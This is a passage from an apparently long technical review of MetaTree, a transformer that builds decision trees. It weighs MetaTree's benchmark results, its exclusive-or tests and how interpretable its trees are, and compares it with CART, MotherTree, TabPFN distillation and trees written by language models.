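On two-class tasks with 100 or 200 rows, MetaTree beat DL8.5, an exact search algorithm that the researchers ran on coarsened features with a ten-minute limit. At 200 rows on TabArena, MetaTree scored 0.632 and DL8.5 scored 0.604. At 800 rows, DL8.5 was ahead. This pattern is consistent with the concern of Zhuang and colleagues that the best tree for a small sample may fit its noise. But the researchers didn't tune the size of DL8.5's trees, and van der Linden and colleagues had found that tuning tree size removes most of this problem.

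Wang and Johansson's benchmark clearly favours CART for a user who wants a depth-5 tree from an ordinary table. It has little bearing on the MetaTree paper's claim about depth-2 trees, because Wang and Johansson didn't test any algorithm at that depth.

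## What did the network learn, and are its trees interpretable?

Zhuang and colleagues say MetaTree is accurate because it can switch between greedy and planned splits depending on the data. Their tests show that it tends to agree with whichever standard algorithm does better on a given table, but this doesn't show that it chooses between two strategies. A single small tree produced by MetaTree is easy to read, but nobody can yet explain why the network picked that tree over others.

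### Does it switch between greedy and planned splits?

Zhuang and colleagues drew 100 samples of 256 rows from each held-out dataset and had MetaTree, CART and GOSDT split each sample. They measured how similar two algorithms' splits were by the correlation between the labels those splits assigned to the rows. They left out samples where the correlation between CART and GOSDT was above 0.7, since it would be hard to tell which one MetaTree resembled. On the rest, MetaTree's splits tended to be closer to those of whichever of the two was more accurate on test rows.

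The researchers then measured the strength of this tendency by calculating how much more similar MetaTree was to CART than to GOSDT, and correlating that with how much more accurate CART was than GOSDT. After they dropped accuracy differences of 8 percentage points or less, the correlation was 0.64 (p = 0.00003). Those values imply only about 35 data points, although the researchers had started with 9,100 samples. The result therefore describes a small set of cases in which one algorithm was far more accurate than the other.

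The correlation could also arise without any switching, because any method that finds good splits will tend to agree more often with the more accurate of two other methods. Suppose that, on a table with two labels, CART's split is right for 80% of cases, GOSDT's for 60% and a third method's for 85%, and that their mistakes are independent. The third method will then agree with CART on 71% of cases and with GOSDT on 57%.

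The researchers describe the score as the accuracy of the splits on test data. If that means the first split alone, the score can't show the benefit of planning, because a planned first split may improve accuracy only after the next split. In the exclusive-or example, the correct first split by itself is right only half the time.

A more direct test would compare MetaTree with a network trained on only one algorithm's trees. Zhuang and colleagues didn't report that comparison, but the Capital One retraining is close to it because all its reference trees came from CART. The retrained network's single trees were nearly as accurate as the original's, so learning from both algorithms seems to have added little. However, the two networks were also trained on different tables, which could have affected their accuracy.

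Zhuang claims more broadly in the thesis that MetaTree learned when each strategy is appropriate, citing its success with trees deeper than its training examples. But MetaTree builds every tree one split at a time, as CART does, and CART can build trees of any depth with a single strategy. Success at depths 3 and 4 shows that the network can find useful splits in smaller groups of rows. The thesis also presents MetaTree as evidence about what language models can learn, but this inference is weak because the network never trained on text.

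### Exclusive-or tests

Exclusive-or problems are better evidence of planning, because greedy algorithms often fail on them. Zhuang and colleagues scattered 256 points over a square, cut the square into rectangles and gave neighbouring rectangles opposite labels. They also flipped some labels and added irrelevant features. The one-level problem needs three splits and the two-level problem needs 15. MetaTree's training data included noisy one-level problems but no two-level ones.

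The best possible accuracy is 100% minus the share of flipped labels. With no flipped labels, MetaTree's tree fell short of this by 3.59 percentage points on the one-level problem and 12.78 on the two-level problem. Random guessing would fall short by about 50 points, so MetaTree solved most of both problems.

The gaps shrink as the noise increases, but that doesn't mean the trees get better. If a tree is wrong about the underlying pattern for a share $e$ of cases, and a share $\eta$ of the labels is flipped, its accuracy is

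$$(1-e)(1-\eta) + e\eta = (1-\eta) - e(1-2\eta).$$

The gap is therefore $e(1-2\eta)$, which falls with noise even if the tree stays the same. Dividing each gap by $1-2\eta$ recovers $e$.

| Labels flipped | Gap, one level | Gap, two levels | Implied $e$, one level | Implied $e$, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.59 | 12.78 | 3.6% | 12.8% |
| 5% | 3.26 | 11.06 | 3.6% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 2.94 | 9.34 | 3.7% | 11.7% |
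| 15% | 2.64 | 7.32 | 3.8% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 2.37 | 4.99 | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 2.04 | 2.05 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

On the one-level problem, noise has little effect on MetaTree, raising the implied error only from 3.6% to 4.1%. The two-level figures are odd, because noisier labels shouldn't help a tree find the pattern. Perhaps the researchers measured accuracy on the same points they used to build the tree. A tree with 16 leaves can fit some of the flipped labels, which would make it look better as noise increases. If so, the two-level results with noise are weak evidence of how well MetaTree generalises.

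It's also unclear how much planning these problems require. The cuts fall at random places, so the two sides of a correct first split often contain different shares of each label, which gives a greedy algorithm some guidance. Zhuang and colleagues show examples in which CART fails, but they don't give its average accuracy. The one-level results still make it likely that MetaTree learned to solve a kind of problem that greedy algorithms often fail to solve. It's an open question whether it can plan for patterns it wasn't trained on.

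### Stability and the network's layers

Zhuang and colleagues also tested how much MetaTree's predictions depend on the sample it receives. They built 100 depth-2 trees per dataset with each algorithm and measured the bias and variance of the predictions. Bias is the distance between the trees' average prediction and the true labels, and variance is the average distance between each tree's predictions and that average. MetaTree had clearly lower variance than CART and GOSDT, and slightly lower bias.

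Low variance is useful in a tree that people will read, since they have less reason to trust a rule that would have come out differently on another sample. But this test compared predictions, and two trees can make similar predictions with different features. The Capital One test also gives some reason to doubt that MetaTree's trees vary less than CART's. If they did, voting should help MetaTree less, because it mainly helps by averaging out variance. But going from one tree to 30 raised accuracy by nearly the same amount for both, 5.4 points for MetaTree and 5.5 for CART. This evidence is indirect, because an ensemble can also gain from using features that a single tree lacks.

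To see how a split forms inside the network, the researchers passed each layer's output directly to the final scoring step, skipping the later layers. On the held-out datasets, the resulting split grew more similar to the final one from layer 1 to layer 8, and its correlation with the final split was nearly 1 at layer 9. The correlation dropped to about 0.2 at layers 10 and 11, before layer 12 produced the final split.

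Zhuang and colleagues suggest that layers 10 and 11 revise the decision, and that stopping at layer 9 might save computation. These layers may instead keep the same decision in a form that the scoring step can't decode, since training applied that step only to layer 12. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the correct value also appears before the last layer in TabPFN. Neither finding explains why a network chooses one feature over another.

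### Is a readable tree enough?

A person can follow a depth-2 tree by hand. Understanding why the network chose the tree's tests is a separate problem, and people disagree about how much it matters.

In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of GOSDT, made the best-known argument for models that are interpretable in themselves. She argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use such models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards, because an explanation can differ from what the model computes. Wang and Johansson cite the paper for the view that people can directly inspect, audit and communicate small trees, which is true of few other models.

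By this standard, a single MetaTree tree is interpretable. The tree makes the predictions, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong. A hospital could check every threshold with its doctors, test the tree on new patients and reject it if it did badly, all without knowing how the tree was built.

The main objection is that a table often allows many trees with nearly the same accuracy, and the choice among them can affect people. Suppose two trees for loan applications are each wrong about a different quarter of applicants. Both are 75% accurate, but they disagree about half of the applicants. Accuracy wouldn't show which tree to use, so the decision for those applicants would depend on a choice nobody can explain.

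People can check how standard algorithms make this choice. Anyone can recompute the impurity drop for CART's split and see how close the runner-up was. GOSDT can prove that no other tree scores better on its stated objective, given the thresholds it may use. MetaTree scores every cell, so a user can see its second choice too. But the scores come from a large network, have no simple justification, and could even depend on the order of the columns.

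An opaque tree-builder could also consistently choose, among equally accurate trees, the one that favours a certain group, either by accident or because someone trained it to. MetaTree shows no sign of this. Comparing outcomes across groups could reveal such a bias, but measuring accuracy alone would not.

For someone who just needs a rule to apply, thorough tests of the tree should be enough, as long as they cover fairness and other outcomes that matter. The objection is stronger when people use a tree to learn about the world, for example to conclude that age matters more than blood pressure. Another tree of equal accuracy might not use age at all. CART has the same problem, but its users can at least see why it split on age.

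MetaTree's ensembles aren't interpretable even by Rudin's standard. A person could follow each of 100 trees, but would struggle to say what change to a case would flip a 52-to-48 vote.

Zhuang and colleagues suggest building MetaTree into the training of language models, but they didn't test this. It would make the tree part of a larger opaque system, and it may be harder than they imply. The cell scores change smoothly with the network's parameters, but picking the highest-scoring cell is a discrete choice, so training through the finished tree would need an approximation.

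### Singh's views on interpretability

Singh, a MetaTree co-author, has since argued for a broader idea of interpretability. In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) count decision trees among inherently interpretable models, but argue that calling a model "interpretable" means little without a particular problem and audience. They expect language models to explain complicated patterns in ordinary language and answer follow-up questions, which a printed tree can't do. They worry most that these explanations may be false.

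They also argue that the best test of an explanation is whether people get better results when they use it, and that asking whether they like it isn't very useful. The MetaTree paper has no such test. It measures the trees' accuracy and assumes that people would find them readable, which is reasonable at depth 2 but less so at depth 4, where a tree can have 15 splits.

Singh's undated slide deck *LLMs & Interpretability* lists MetaTree beside TabPFN and GAMformer, a transformer that outputs a different kind of readable model. All three appear in a part of the talk about how transformers can provide "new, actionable info from data", with the warning "If we are careful". The slides don't assess MetaTree itself.

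By May 2026, Singh's intended readers had changed to AI agents. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic-imodels* that researchers should design models that agents can read, because agents increasingly analyse data. They gave a language model the printed form of a fitted model and asked it questions, such as what the fitted model would predict for a given case. The fitted model's interpretability score was the share of questions the language model answered correctly.

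TabPFN scored 0.17 and a tree-based model with eight leaves scored 0.66. Coding agents then wrote new kinds of models to improve both this score and accuracy. One of these models scored 0.71 and predicted almost as well as TabPFN. The researchers didn't include MetaTree, and their results are for predicting numbers, whereas MetaTree predicts categories. The results still weaken the case for using a network to build trees, since an agent can design a readable model whose fitting procedure is ordinary code that people can inspect.

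### Other ways to produce readable trees

Researchers have found other ways to turn what a large network has learned into a small tree. MotherTree, the transformer that Wang and Johansson trained without reference trees, summarises the rows of each class as a list of numbers and generates the whole tree from these summaries. Each split can depend on the splits above it. The program then sets each leaf to the shares of labels among the training rows that reach it. A variant, MotherTree-Tune, then spends a few seconds adjusting the whole tree to the user's table.

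Wang and Johansson also tested distillation, in which a simpler model learns from the output of a stronger one. They had TabPFN predict label probabilities for the training rows, drew a new label for each row from those probabilities, and added the relabelled rows to the original table. CART then built a tree from the doubled table. Each split still follows CART's rule, so a person can recompute it, but half the labels come from an opaque network.

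In a third method, from 2025, Ricardo Knauer and colleagues had language models write a tree from a description of the dataset, without seeing its rows. Wang and Johansson ran this method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table compares the AUC of the three methods and CART on the benchmark where CART beat MetaTree throughout.

| Tasks | Rows | CART | MotherTree-Tune | CART with TabPFN labels | Language model |
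|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena, two classes | 100 | 0.647 | 0.663 | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| | 1,000 | 0.731 | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.679 |
| TabArena, more classes | 100 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.736 | 0.634 |
| | 1,000 | 0.824 | 0.779 | 0.826 | 0.679 |
| OpenML, two classes | 100 | 0.709 | 0.759 | 0.712 | 0.659 |
| | 1,000 | 0.783 | 0.797 | 0.788 | 0.687 |
| OpenML, more classes | 100 | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.718 |
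| | 1,000 | 0.853 | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.759 |

MotherTree-Tune beat CART in three of the four groups with 100 rows, but in only one with 1,000. The version without tuning also did better compared with CART when there was less data. On two-class TabArena tasks, it scored 0.668 against CART's 0.647 at 100 rows, but 0.722 against 0.731 at 1,000. On TabArena tasks with more classes, it was well behind CART at 100 rows, scoring 0.675 against 0.748.

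MotherTree's advantage on small tables supports the idea behind MetaTree, that training on other tables can help a network build a better tree. Wang and Johansson also tested MotherTree on exclusive-or problems with up to five relevant features, adding misleading features that each matched the label up to 70% of the time. As they added more misleading features, MotherTree-Tune's accuracy fell more slowly than that of most other methods, though it didn't fully solve the harder problems.

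MotherTree's trees can be hard to read even when they are accurate. Because every tree has the same shape, some branches may be impossible to reach, such as a branch for people over 40 after a test that only lets through people under 30. Wang and Johansson found fewer of these contradictions in MotherTree's trees than in trees trained from scratch with the same design, but some remained.

TabPFN's labels raised CART's score by 0.002 to 0.007 in three of the four groups at 1,000 rows, but lowered it in three groups at 100 rows. These differences are small, so distillation is of little use here unless the user already has TabPFN running.

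Trees written by language models did worst in this comparison, but they do better when the model has a smaller role and there is very little data. In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the names and types of the columns, but no rows, and asked it for separate tests, such as whether age is at least 20, with a confidence score for each. A program then arranged the tests into a tree, placing the highest-confidence tests first and breaking ties by Gini impurity on the labelled examples. Finally, the language model reviewed each leaf and could change its label.

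With two labelled examples per class, these trees averaged 75.3% accuracy on eight datasets, compared with 63.7% for CART. Two earlier methods that produced trees without any examples averaged 62.6% and 56.4%. The advantage over CART can shrink quickly with more data. On a dataset of nursery-school applications, the new method led CART by 41 points with three examples in total, but by only 4 points with 48.

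The language model's advantage comes from using the meaning of the columns, which MetaTree can't do because its input doesn't include their names. Language models predicted much less accurately when Qiu and colleagues removed the column names and task descriptions. Some of the advantage could come from public datasets in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the comparison on six newer datasets. Using column names also makes the choice of tests easier to question, since a doctor can judge whether a proposed link between age and an illness makes medical sense. But the language model's biases may carry over into the tree, and any reason it gives for a test may be false.
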